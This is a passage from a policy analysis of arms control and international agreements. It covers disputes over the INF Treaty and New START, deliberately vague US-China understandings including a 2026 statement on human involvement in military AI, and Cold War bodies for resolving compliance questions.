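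The strongest of the three charges concerned the Mk-41 launcher, which fires both Tomahawk cruise missiles and defensive interceptors from American ships. In 2016 the United States began operating a missile defence site in Romania with a land-based version, which Russia called a banned launcher. The Americans replied that the Romanian version lacked the software and equipment for Tomahawks and that they had never fired a cruise missile from it.

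The dispute was partly about facts and partly about what the treaty meant. Inspectors could have checked whether the launchers in Romania were able to fire Tomahawks, but the treaty's rule depended on what a party had tested, not on what a launcher could do. Washington therefore had the stronger legal case, but Moscow's worry had some basis. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk-41 launcher on land. The Pentagon said that the launcher was not set up like the one in Romania, the kind of claim an inspection could have checked.

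Russia offered such a swap at a final meeting in Geneva on 15 January 2019. According to press reports, Russia would display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned range, and the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting infrastructure. Andrea Thompson, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile could fly.

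She had a point. Eight days later Russia showed foreign military attachés the 9M729's canister, which could not reveal how much fuel the missile carried. Russian officers said the missile was longer than a similar legal one only because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials stayed away. Still, the United States could have offered to open the Romanian site in return for measurements of the missile's fuel tank and weight. A Russian refusal would have strengthened the American case. If Russia had agreed, the measurements would probably have confirmed the violation, so the exchange seems unlikely to have saved the treaty unless Moscow was also willing to give up the missile.

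### How each side can call its own non-compliance lawful

President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. That December his Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, found Russia in "material breach" and gave it 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave the six months' notice of withdrawal that the treaty required. The suspension released it from the treaty's limits at once, whereas notice alone would have kept it bound until August. Putin announced a Russian suspension soon after the American one, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

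Pompeo's phrase comes from Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets one party to a two-party treaty suspend or terminate it if the other commits a material breach. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty without legal justification or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Without this rule, an honest party would have to stay bound while its rival cheated.

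But each party decides for itself whether a breach has occurred. Suppose country A tests a missile that country B considers illegal. B declares a material breach and stops admitting A's inspectors. A believes, or says it believes, that its missile is legal, so it treats B's refusal as the first real breach and stops sending data. Neither is now complying, and both cite Article 60. If A did cheat, only B is right, but A can make the same legal argument.

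Under the Convention, a party that invokes a breach must notify the other, normally wait three months, and seek a peaceful settlement if the other objects. But the parties need not take a dispute under Article 60 to a court whose ruling binds them both. Where a court does have jurisdiction, it can expose a weak claim. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that Czechoslovakia's breaches had entitled it to end a treaty on dams along the Danube. Hungary had given notice before the breach occurred, and its own earlier violations had helped cause it. No court examined the INF charges. Russia, the probable violator, suspended the treaty in response to an American suspension and then had a legal argument for keeping the missile.

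Putin then offered a weaker form of restraint, promising that Russia would not deploy missiles of the formerly banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO dismissed the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Ukraine says Russia fired that missile at it in 2022. In November 2024 Russia used the Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile that the treaty would also have banned. On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry said that Russia no longer considered itself bound by Putin's moratorium. It cited American launchers sent to Denmark, the Philippines and Australia, including the Typhon, which is derived from the Mk-41. By then the moratorium can't have been restraining Russia much.

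### New START loses its inspectors, then its data

New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 800 launchers, of which no more than 700 could be deployed. It also required each party to exchange data, notify the other of changes and admit inspectors, but these checks broke down long before the limits did.

The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from working on equal terms. Visas and flight permits might have resolved that complaint. The treaty's consultative commission was due to discuss inspections in November, but Russia called off the meeting, and in January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was not complying.

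Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending New START. His conditions for returning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that arms control talks include Britain and France. No information from inspections of American warheads would have met either condition. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* describes the suspension as an attempt to use the treaty as leverage against American aid to Ukraine.

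Moscow did have one complaint about the treaty itself. To get below the limits, the United States had converted some bombers and four launch tubes on each missile submarine so that they no longer counted. Russia said for years that it could not confirm that these were really incapable of nuclear use, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) still cited unsatisfactory implementation among its reasons. The two sides disagreed partly about whether "incapable" meant for now or for good. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for converting submarine tubes after 1 March 2026, when the treaty would no longer apply. That suggests the Russians were right to think the change reversible, though it does not prove a violation.

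New START allowed withdrawal but had no clause on suspension, and the United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid. It then withheld its own data as a "countermeasure", the legal term for an otherwise unlawful act meant to push a rival back into compliance. Both governments were then holding back what the treaty required, and each had a legal explanation. In March 2023 a senior Russian diplomat said Moscow had also stopped giving notice of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). A day later Russia said it would keep announcing launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

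The limits seem to have more or less held. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the ceiling. Because Russia was so close to the limit and there were no inspections, the State Department could not certify its compliance for 2024. The department thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit for parts of the year, but had high confidence that it had not done so on a large scale. According to BusinessDay, the Russian ministry said both countries had voluntarily committed to the numbers. On that view, the treaty had become a pair of political pledges, much as SALT II did.

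### Expiry and the months since

On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States acted "in a similar spirit" (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*). The offer did not include verification. Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. On the eve of the treaty's expiry, the Russian Foreign Ministry said that the two sides were no longer bound by "any obligations or symmetrical declarations" (Kyiv Post, *Russia Says It Is No Longer Bound by Nuclear Obligations*).

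New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Kremlin confirmed reports that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits informally for six months, but American officials did not. Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). This is parallel restraint without an agreement. Yeaw, of the State Department, had meanwhile rejected the Russian offer and called New START a "bad deal".

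Outsiders can no longer check Lavrov's promise with much precision. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimated that Russia had about 1,596 warheads on deployed missiles and another 200 or so at bomber bases. The first figure alone is slightly above the 1,550 limit, yet they judged that Russia appeared to remain below the limits. An estimate based on satellite images and official statements cannot reliably detect a difference of 46 warheads. A large increase would be easier to notice, though perhaps not immediately.

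Both countries could expand quickly if they chose to:

- The United States could load bombers within days or weeks. Adding a realistic 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines would take many months, and reopening the converted tubes could take years.
- Russia could add roughly 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Loading the submarines could take months, and the land-based missiles several years.

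The Federation of American Scientists calculates that the American and Russian arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded as many warheads as its missiles and bombers can carry, but considers this highly unlikely. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators for New START, warned senators that Russia could pull ahead if the United States started such a race. Russia has been slow to field its newer weapons. In May 2026 it announced a successful flight of the Sarmat, a heavy missile that it had first planned to introduce in 2018.

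Diplomacy has produced little. In July 2026 Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed Washington for the treaty's lapse and accused it of being ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire* (2026). By October the two countries had no strategic limits, no unofficial understandings and no talks on new limits, according to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. On 20 October Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the situation "extremely dangerous" and said future talks could not ignore the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

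Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date and announced no arms control talks. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and China still wants the other two to make substantial cuts first, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

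### Cause or pretext?

One explanation is that disputes over compliance destroyed the two treaties. Unresolved charges piled up, verification stopped, and American politicians concluded that agreements with Moscow were worthless. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, writes that Russia's violation led Trump to leave the INF Treaty. In 2023, members of the House Armed Services Committee called Biden's extension of New START naive because Russia "cannot be trusted". Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, defends Trump's decision on New START partly by arguing that Russia had flouted the treaty for years before ceasing to implement it.

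The other explanation is that each government's interests had changed, and the disputes gave it a respectable reason to act on them. The INF Treaty barred Russia from matching its neighbours' intermediate-range missiles, a problem the United States did not have. The Deep Cuts Commission's *INF Treaty Compliance* reports this view among critics in Moscow, along with lasting resentment that Gorbachev gave up the SS-23, a missile whose range was below the treaty's 500-kilometre floor. In *No Losers*, Perkovich argues that cheating can be a sign that the military balance has shifted against a party since it signed, and thinks Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way. He also notes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. One reason may be that cheating is riskier for a government that faces opposition parties and a free press.

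American interests had changed too. When Trump announced the INF withdrawal, he cited both Russia's violation and China, which the treaty did not bind. DiNanno, his under secretary for arms control, said in 2026 that New START's limits were "no longer relevant" while another nuclear power was expanding its arsenal.

For New START, changed interests explain more. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021, so even perfect compliance would not have kept it in force after February 2026. Putin's conditions for ending the suspension were about the war in Ukraine and the British and French arsenals. Both countries seem to have stayed roughly within the treaty's limits even after the data exchanges stopped. This counts against the idea that a dispute over the terms had wrecked the bargain, and against Trachtenberg's broader claim that Moscow has no interest in mutual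 restraint. It is less clear whether changed interests explain the American refusal of an informal extension. Officials mainly cited China, but an offer without verification, from a country that had stopped sharing data, was also less valuable than the original treaty.

The INF case is harder, because the charge that Washington used to justify leaving was almost certainly true. The charge could still have been a pretext, and Trump might have left over China anyway. But China already had many missiles in the ranges the treaty covered when the Obama administration insisted that the treaty served American interests, and in December 2017 Trump's State Department still called it a pillar of international security. If Russia had given up the 9M729 while it was still in testing, the Americans who wanted to leave would have had only the argument about China, and the treaty might have lasted some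 years longer.

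## Vague and unwritten agreements between the United States and China

The United States and China have issued short statements, some only a sentence long, and mostly left the key terms undefined, whereas American and Soviet negotiators spent years defining missiles, launchers and ranges. Some of this vagueness comes from haste, but much of it is deliberate ambiguity, in which negotiators choose words they know the two governments will read differently.

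Vague wording lets governments sign agreements when precise wording would expose a disagreement. Each government can then describe the agreement to its own public in the most favorable way. Vagueness also postpones the dispute, and each side may expect to be in a stronger position by then.

In the communiqué that established diplomatic relations in 1979, the United States "acknowledges the Chinese position" that there is one China and Taiwan is part of it. American officials say this means only that they have noted the position, but the Chinese text uses *chengren*, which usually means "recognise". This difference has lasted for more than four decades, probably because officials rarely have to do anything that depends on which verb is right.

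Ambiguity can prolong an agreement when the parties can leave the open question unanswered, but it only postpones a dispute when one of them will soon have to take an action that in effect answers the question, such as granting or refusing an export licence.

### Arms for Taiwan, 1982

The 1979 communiqué left American arms sales to Taiwan unresolved, and China wanted an end date for them. The two governments negotiated for ten months, according to *Negotiation of the 17 August 1982 U.S.—PRC Arms Communiqué* (2009). China Business Intelligence recounts that James Lilley, the American representative in Taipei, objected to an earlier draft that would have ended the sales, and that Reagan said he would rather risk a downgrading of relations with Beijing. In July 1982 Reagan's national security adviser, William Clark, reported in *Further Negotiations with the Chinese* that China had dropped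 its demand for an end date.

In the communiqué of 17 August 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982), the United States said it was not seeking "a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan". It said its sales would not exceed the level of recent years "either in qualitative or in quantitative terms", and that it "intends gradually to reduce" them, "leading, over a period of time, to a final resolution".

The negotiators gave no figure for the level of arms sales in recent years, no rate of reduction and no date. They also did not specify what the "final resolution" would resolve, so Beijing could take it to mean the end of arms sales and Washington a peaceful settlement between China and Taiwan.

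Reagan said publicly that day that the communiqué "preserves principles on both sides". In a private memorandum to Shultz and Weinberger, he wrote that American willingness to reduce arms sales was "conditioned absolutely" on China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution. He added that the United States would maintain Taiwan's defence capability relative to China's. The American Institute in Taiwan reproduces the memorandum in *U.S.-PRC Joint Communique (1982)*. An American cable to Lilley ended with the assurance that "U.S. arms sales to Taiwan will continue".

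The communiqué's ceiling on arms sales to Taiwan can conflict with the standard in Reagan's private memorandum. If China doubled its air force, the ceiling would still bar the United States from selling Taiwan more aircraft than before, but under Reagan's memorandum it should sell more. Reagan read the American promises on arms as conditional on China's peaceful intentions, and the text gave him some basis for this. In it, the United States said it appreciated China's policy of "striving for a peaceful resolution", and its promises began "Having in mind the foregoing statements of both sides". But nothing in the communiqué makes those promises conditional.

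For about a decade, the United States reduced its arms sales to Taiwan slightly each year, by its own inflation-adjusted figures. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters for about $6 billion, which is very hard to reconcile with any limit based on sales around 1980. Bush said the communiqué still stood. China protested and stopped attending talks on limiting arms sales to the Middle East, but did not renounce the communiqué.

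Reagan's memorandum stayed secret until 2019, when the Trump administration declassified it to emphasise the link between arms sales and peace, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). A Chinese government spokesman called the memorandum "totally wrong and invalid" (Zhang, 2019). Beijing still treats the 1982 communiqué and its two predecessors as the political foundation of the relationship. They have lasted well in that role, but the 1982 communiqué's limit on arms sales had largely eroded after ten years.

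### Commercial cyber-theft, 2015

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi Jinping publicly pledged that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with such theft the year before, and in the weeks before Xi's visit American officials made it known that they were preparing sanctions.

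The security company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China, reported in June 2016 that successful break-ins had dropped from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, which probably reinforced it. FireEye also credited China's reorganisation of its military and the publicity that earlier hacking had attracted. Some of the drop may reflect stealthier hackers, because a company can count only the break-ins it detects.

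In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with stealing data from dozens of companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and the Justice Department said the thefts broke the 2015 promise. The Chinese government called the charges fabricated.

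The pledge banned stealing from companies to give other companies a competitive advantage, but not spying on them for other purposes. The United States had insisted on this distinction because its own agencies also break into foreign companies. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the National Security Agency had penetrated the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. The US government says that such operations serve national security and that it doesn't pass what it learns to American firms.

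That distinction is harder to apply in China, where the state owns many large companies and the government treats industrial strength as a matter of security. If hackers steal the design of an airliner's engine and a state-owned manufacturer uses it, an American prosecutor would call this commercial theft. A Chinese official could call it national security espionage, since the same knowledge helps to build military engines. Beijing generally denied the hacking and did not make this argument in public, so outsiders can only infer that its agencies relied on it. Intent is also nearly impossible to observe, and even after tracing an intrusion, investigators still had to show who had used the stolen files.

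### The Geneva trade truce, 2025

The trade truce of May 2025 combined exact terms with a vague one. By then American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145%, and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125%. In a joint statement on 12 May, after talks in Geneva, each side agreed to cut its rate by 115 percentage points by 14 May, partly through a 90-day suspension. The vague term was China's promise to "adopt all necessary administrative measures to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April.

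Both sides cut their tariffs on time, but they disagreed over China's countermeasures. On 4 April China had begun to require export licences for seven rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars and weapons. The Americans expected China to stop restricting these exports under its Geneva promise, since it had imposed the controls after 2 April and clearly in retaliation. But the licences applied to buyers in every country, so Beijing could say that the controls were not "against the United States". China lifted some penalties on named American companies, but it kept the licensing system and approved licences slowly.

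The United States had promised nothing about its own export controls. The day after the joint statement, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world could break American rules. It later restricted sales to China of software for designing chips. On 30 May, 18 days after the joint statement, Trump wrote that China had "totally violated" the agreement. On 2 June China's commerce ministry replied that the United States had seriously undermined it, citing the chip warning, the software restrictions and a plan to revoke Chinese students' visas.

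Negotiators repaired the truce in London that June, but the two sides escalated again in the autumn. The United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms, China announced broad new controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. On 30 October, Trump and Xi agreed in Busan, South Korea, to suspend these measures. Josh Lipsky of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned in *What does the Trump-Xi meeting mean for trade, technology, security, and beyond?* that a single "misstep or misinterpretation" could restart the escalation.

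The two governments still described the new deal differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) said China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. AFP's *Fentanyl, beans and Ukraine* (2025) reported that China's commerce ministry said it had suspended restrictions for one year. But this time each side had named particular measures and suspended them for the same fixed period, so each could check whether the other had complied. The two governments have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

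### The Shenzhen understanding, 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding about AI in warfare. His words are in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) He described the understanding in three ways:

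- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These rules differ because "any military decisions" would cover a drone's choice of a single target, while a rule about launching major operations would let the drone make that choice. Bessent was speaking in an interview, not drafting a text, but no better record of the terms is public. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that none of the written statements released after the talks contains the agreement.

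The Chinese account is more general. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reported that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presented this as something Xi had urged, not as an agreement between the two men, and its report of his remarks on AI did not mention weapons. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary named no limits on military systems either, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

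Xi had already called for human control of AI during his visit to Washington in September, according to City News Service's *Xi Calls for Stable, Constructive China-US Ties*. Bessent had used similar language in a speech on 10 November, before the Shenzhen meeting, when he spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Perhaps each leader repeated a position he already held, the other did not object, and Bessent reported the result as a deal. Or they may have agreed on more in private.

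Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", which suggests that the rules were still to come. He gave no details of what the rules would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

The leaders could have put the understanding in writing. Trump, Xi and Putin issued their joint declaration on nuclear risks the same day, and all three governments published nearly identical versions, according to Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. Its other points covered United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the legal immunity of officials. Military AI could have been covered in a sentence, but the two armies would then have had to abide by its wording. Leaving it out also meant that Trump had less to explain at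 home. In September American officials had been discussing guardrails with China while he publicly rejected them, according to the headline of Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

TechRadar's *Trump et Xi Jinping s'accordent* reported that neither government has explained which operations count as "major", how far a person must be "involved", or how anyone would check. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An officer who spends two seconds approving each target proposed by software is involved, but it is hard to say what that involvement adds.

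### The written understandings on AI

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. An official Chinese summary of the meeting also included this point.

The Lima statement left "human control" undefined, and neither side can verify that the other is complying. A president might formally make the decision while relying on an AI system that wrongly reports incoming missiles. But a decision to use nuclear weapons is rare, momentous and easy to recognise, so the two governments are unlikely to disagree about what the statement covers. They also gave up very little by agreeing to it, because neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding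 covers far more of what armies do, including things that both may want to automate.

The other written commitments on AI set up ways for the two governments to talk but set no limits on AI. In May 2026 the governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September both announced a more definite form for the dialogue and a new channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said in its fact sheet that the purpose of the dialogue was "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and that the next exchange would take place by November (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

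The fact sheet did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what notice each side would owe the other. At the talks before the summit, the Americans had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but each government judges for itself what threatens its security. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

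This vagueness does less harm than vagueness in a limit. If Beijing calls about something Washington considers trivial, Washington loses only the time the call takes. If Beijing stays silent about something serious, Washington is no worse off than before the channel existed, unless it takes the silence as reassurance.

### One drone swarm and several readings

Suppose a coastal force keeps 300 armed drones in containers. An officer marks out an area of sea, permits attacks on warships and radars, sets a six-hour limit and orders the launch. The drones share sensor data, choose targets jointly and strike forty. No person looks at any of these targets before the drones strike it. A supervisor can recall the drones as long as the radio link works.

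If the United States owned the swarm, its government could say that a human had launched the operation, which would satisfy the last of Bessent's sentences. It could also cite the 2023 version of a Pentagon directive, which requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

A Chinese government could defend the same swarm just as easily. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China listed features of the autonomous weapons that concerned it, including that no human intervenes at any point in an attack and that the weapon cannot be stopped once it has started. A swarm with a launch order and a recall button has neither feature. China could also say that the drones had remained "under human control", the phrase Xinhua reported.

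Each government could also accuse the other over an identical swarm, which makes the swarm disputed conduct in the terms used here. The software chose forty targets on its own, but Bessent said humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes. Centrum.cz asks whether approving the whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each attack, and no public source answers that. It is also unclear what counts as "major", since the operation as a whole certainly qualifies but perhaps none of the strikes does if each is counted separately.

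A drone swarm that needs human permission for each strike looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, because the difference is in the software, which engineers can change overnight. Inspectors would need to see the targeting code, which few armies would show a rival. This may be a case in which no deal is possible under Coe and Vaynman's model.

So accusations would probably come only after something had gone wrong. Suppose the swarm sinks the other country's patrol ship in peacetime. The most calming explanation would be that the software had made a mistake and nobody had ordered the attack, but giving it would come close to admitting that no human was properly involved. The owner might prefer to say nothing, and the other side might then conclude that the attack was deliberate. The agreement could reduce this problem with a clause that protects a government from blame for breach if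 it promptly reports a malfunction through the incident channel.

### Why some vague agreements last

The vague agreements that survived left open questions that could wait. China and the United States could disagree about the "final resolution" for Taiwan because the communiqué set no date for it. The meaning of "countermeasures" in the Geneva agreement mattered as soon as a Chinese official had to approve or refuse the next shipment of magnets, and the accusations came within three weeks.

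The Geneva statement is a useful comparison because the same governments agreed to both specific and vague terms on the same day. They carried out the tariff cuts, which had numbers and a deadline, but disputed the promise that had no list of measures or test for compliance. Tariffs are also public, so each government could see at once that the other had complied. Compliance with the Busan suspensions was similarly easy to see.

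Whether an agreement lasts also depends on what each party would lose by walking away. Beijing tolerated the F-16 sale without renouncing the communiqué, probably because it regards the communiqué as part of the basis for the whole relationship. China had less to lose by breaking the 2015 pledge. Obama's threat of sanctions had given Beijing a reason to comply, but by late 2018 the United States had already imposed tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods, partly over technology theft, so China had less to gain by restraining hackers.

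But an agreement can last without restraining either side much. The 1982 communiqué lasted partly because each side could act on its own reading without ending the agreement, which also made it a weak limit. The Lima statement has lasted so far, but it may not have changed what either side was going to do. Four cases and a few related statements can't establish a general rule, but none of them shows vague wording restraining a government for long from something it badly wanted to do. Two governments that wanted a verified pause in AI development would need terms more like the tariff schedule. The AI companies' own pledges have some of the same gaps as the vague agreements.

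The Shenzhen understanding has no deadline and requires no visible action, so it could last for years. But like the cyber pledge, it concerns conduct that each side will keep secret, and neither government has said what it would do about a breach. It will probably restrain little unless the two governments settle at least one of its terms. The most useful one to settle would be whether a single human approval can cover many strikes. Agreement on this will be harder once either army has built its plans around one answer.

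## Commissions, clarifications and exit clauses: which terms make agreements last

Negotiators who expect disputes can create a commission to hear complaints, schedule regular reviews, limit how long the agreement runs and say how a party may leave. It is hard to tell how much these terms help, because governments that write careful agreements may also be the ones that most want to keep them.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

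Washington and Moscow set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to oversee the SALT I agreements. It had no judge and no power to punish anyone. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted. The two teams met in Geneva at least twice a year and began their sixteenth session in August 1979. That September, Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, and Sidney Graybeal, a former commissioner, explained the commission's work to senators in a secret hearing. The declassified transcript is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

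On the American side, a query began when intelligence analysts noticed something such as an odd radar or a new silo. Officials from several agencies compared it with the agreement's text and recommended whether to ask Moscow about it, and the President decided. The American commissioner then told his Soviet counterpart what he wanted to discuss, in advance if possible. The two could also exchange messages between sessions.

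One query was about extra silos of a different design that the United States found the Soviets building at several launch sites in 1973. SALT I barred both sides from starting new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, but the Soviets said the silos were hardened control centres for launching missiles. The Americans discussed the silos with them in 1975 and 1976 while intelligence agencies kept watching. In early 1977 the Americans decided the explanation was true and closed the case.

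The commission also dealt with a dispute over what SALT I prohibited. The agreement banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification, but exempted existing construction practices. American crews had long put small shelters over Minuteman missile silos while they worked on them. In 1973 they began using prefabricated shelters of about 250 square metres, nearly four times the size of the largest earlier ones. The Soviets called this concealment. The Americans answered that the shelters only kept out the weather. But after both sides confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification, the Americans cut the size by almost half in 1977. The Soviets still objected, so in May 1979 the Americans stopped using the shelters, and the two sides wrote the rule into SALT II.

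The United States never had to admit a breach. The Soviet Union was also able to change course without admitting one when the Americans asked about a radar from its SA-5 air defence system, which seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles in tests. The Soviets denied testing it for missile defence, which the ABM Treaty forbade, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. Russia could not back down as quietly over the 9M729 missile after the United States accused it publicly in 2014.

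Sometimes a party reported its own lapse. In early 1976 the Soviets told the Americans, before the Americans could raise it, that they were late in dismantling 41 old missile launchers that they had replaced with new ones on submarines. They promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more submarines with the replacement launchers begin sea trials until then, and they kept both promises.

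Graybeal thought privacy made such exchanges possible, because the two sides could clear up an ambiguity before outsiders concluded that someone had cheated. The commission's rules barred either side from publishing the proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. The Soviets complained when American newspapers speculated about violations before a special session in 1975, and again when Washington published a compliance report in 1978. Secrecy also forces voters to take the results on trust, although the government briefed several committees of Congress.

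By July 1979 the Americans had raised eight questions and the Soviets six. A former employee of the American arms control agency later wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record* that the commission had satisfactorily resolved them all. That slightly overstates the commission's success, because the commissioners put off the argument over the SS-19 missile, and the SALT II negotiators ended it by defining "heavy" to exclude the missile.

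The same writer blamed the Reagan administration for the commission's failure in the 1980s. He said Defense Secretary Weinberger had ordered the American commissioner to use the sessions only to accuse the Soviets, not to explore questionable practices with them. Weinberger called the commission "an Orwellian memory hole" in 1985. Reagan, however, pointed to "extensive exchanges" there on Soviet noncompliance in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. Both accounts could be true, since those exchanges may have consisted of American accusations.

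The accusations were also public by then. In 1984 the White House released a summary of an advisory committee's report charging the Soviets with "material breaches" of half of their 26 arms agreements, according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*. In *Arms Control Discourse*, a thesis on the commission, Everard argues that such charges left it less able to hold a useful dialogue. A government looks weak if it announces a violation and then accepts a private clarification.

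But American tactics can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviets were lying about the Krasnoyarsk radar. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* lists American officials' expectation that the commission would produce satisfactory answers among the false assumptions of the SALT years. A more sympathetic article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *SCC*, conceded that the commission could succeed only when leaders on both sides wanted a solution. In repeated-game terms, a commission can reduce how often the parties misread each other, but it does little about a party that has decided to cheat.

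### Yearly reviews between navies

The American and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the May 1972 Moscow summit that also produced SALT I. In the late 1960s their ships had bumped each other and their aircraft had made threatening passes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the agreement requires captains to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep surveillance ships at a safe distance. It bans simulated attacks, aerobatics over ships and shining lights at a ship's bridge. Naval attachés in the two capitals pass on reports of incidents, and the navies meet every year to review them.

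Vice Admiral Weinel, who led the American delegation to the first review in 1973, told his team to take no interest in secrets and to accept that the Russians could be right (quoted in Winkler 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*). These instructions addressed the problem Coe and Vaynman identified with inspections, since a meeting about safety would not have lasted long if either side had used it for spying. The review led to a protocol that extended protection to merchant ships.

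The agreement faced a harder test in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April, the United States counted eight Soviet violations around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the American navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow in May. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected that the Soviets might call a postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress for violations. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that Cifrino's argument won. The Americans went to Moscow, where their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan, but they skipped the lavish social events.

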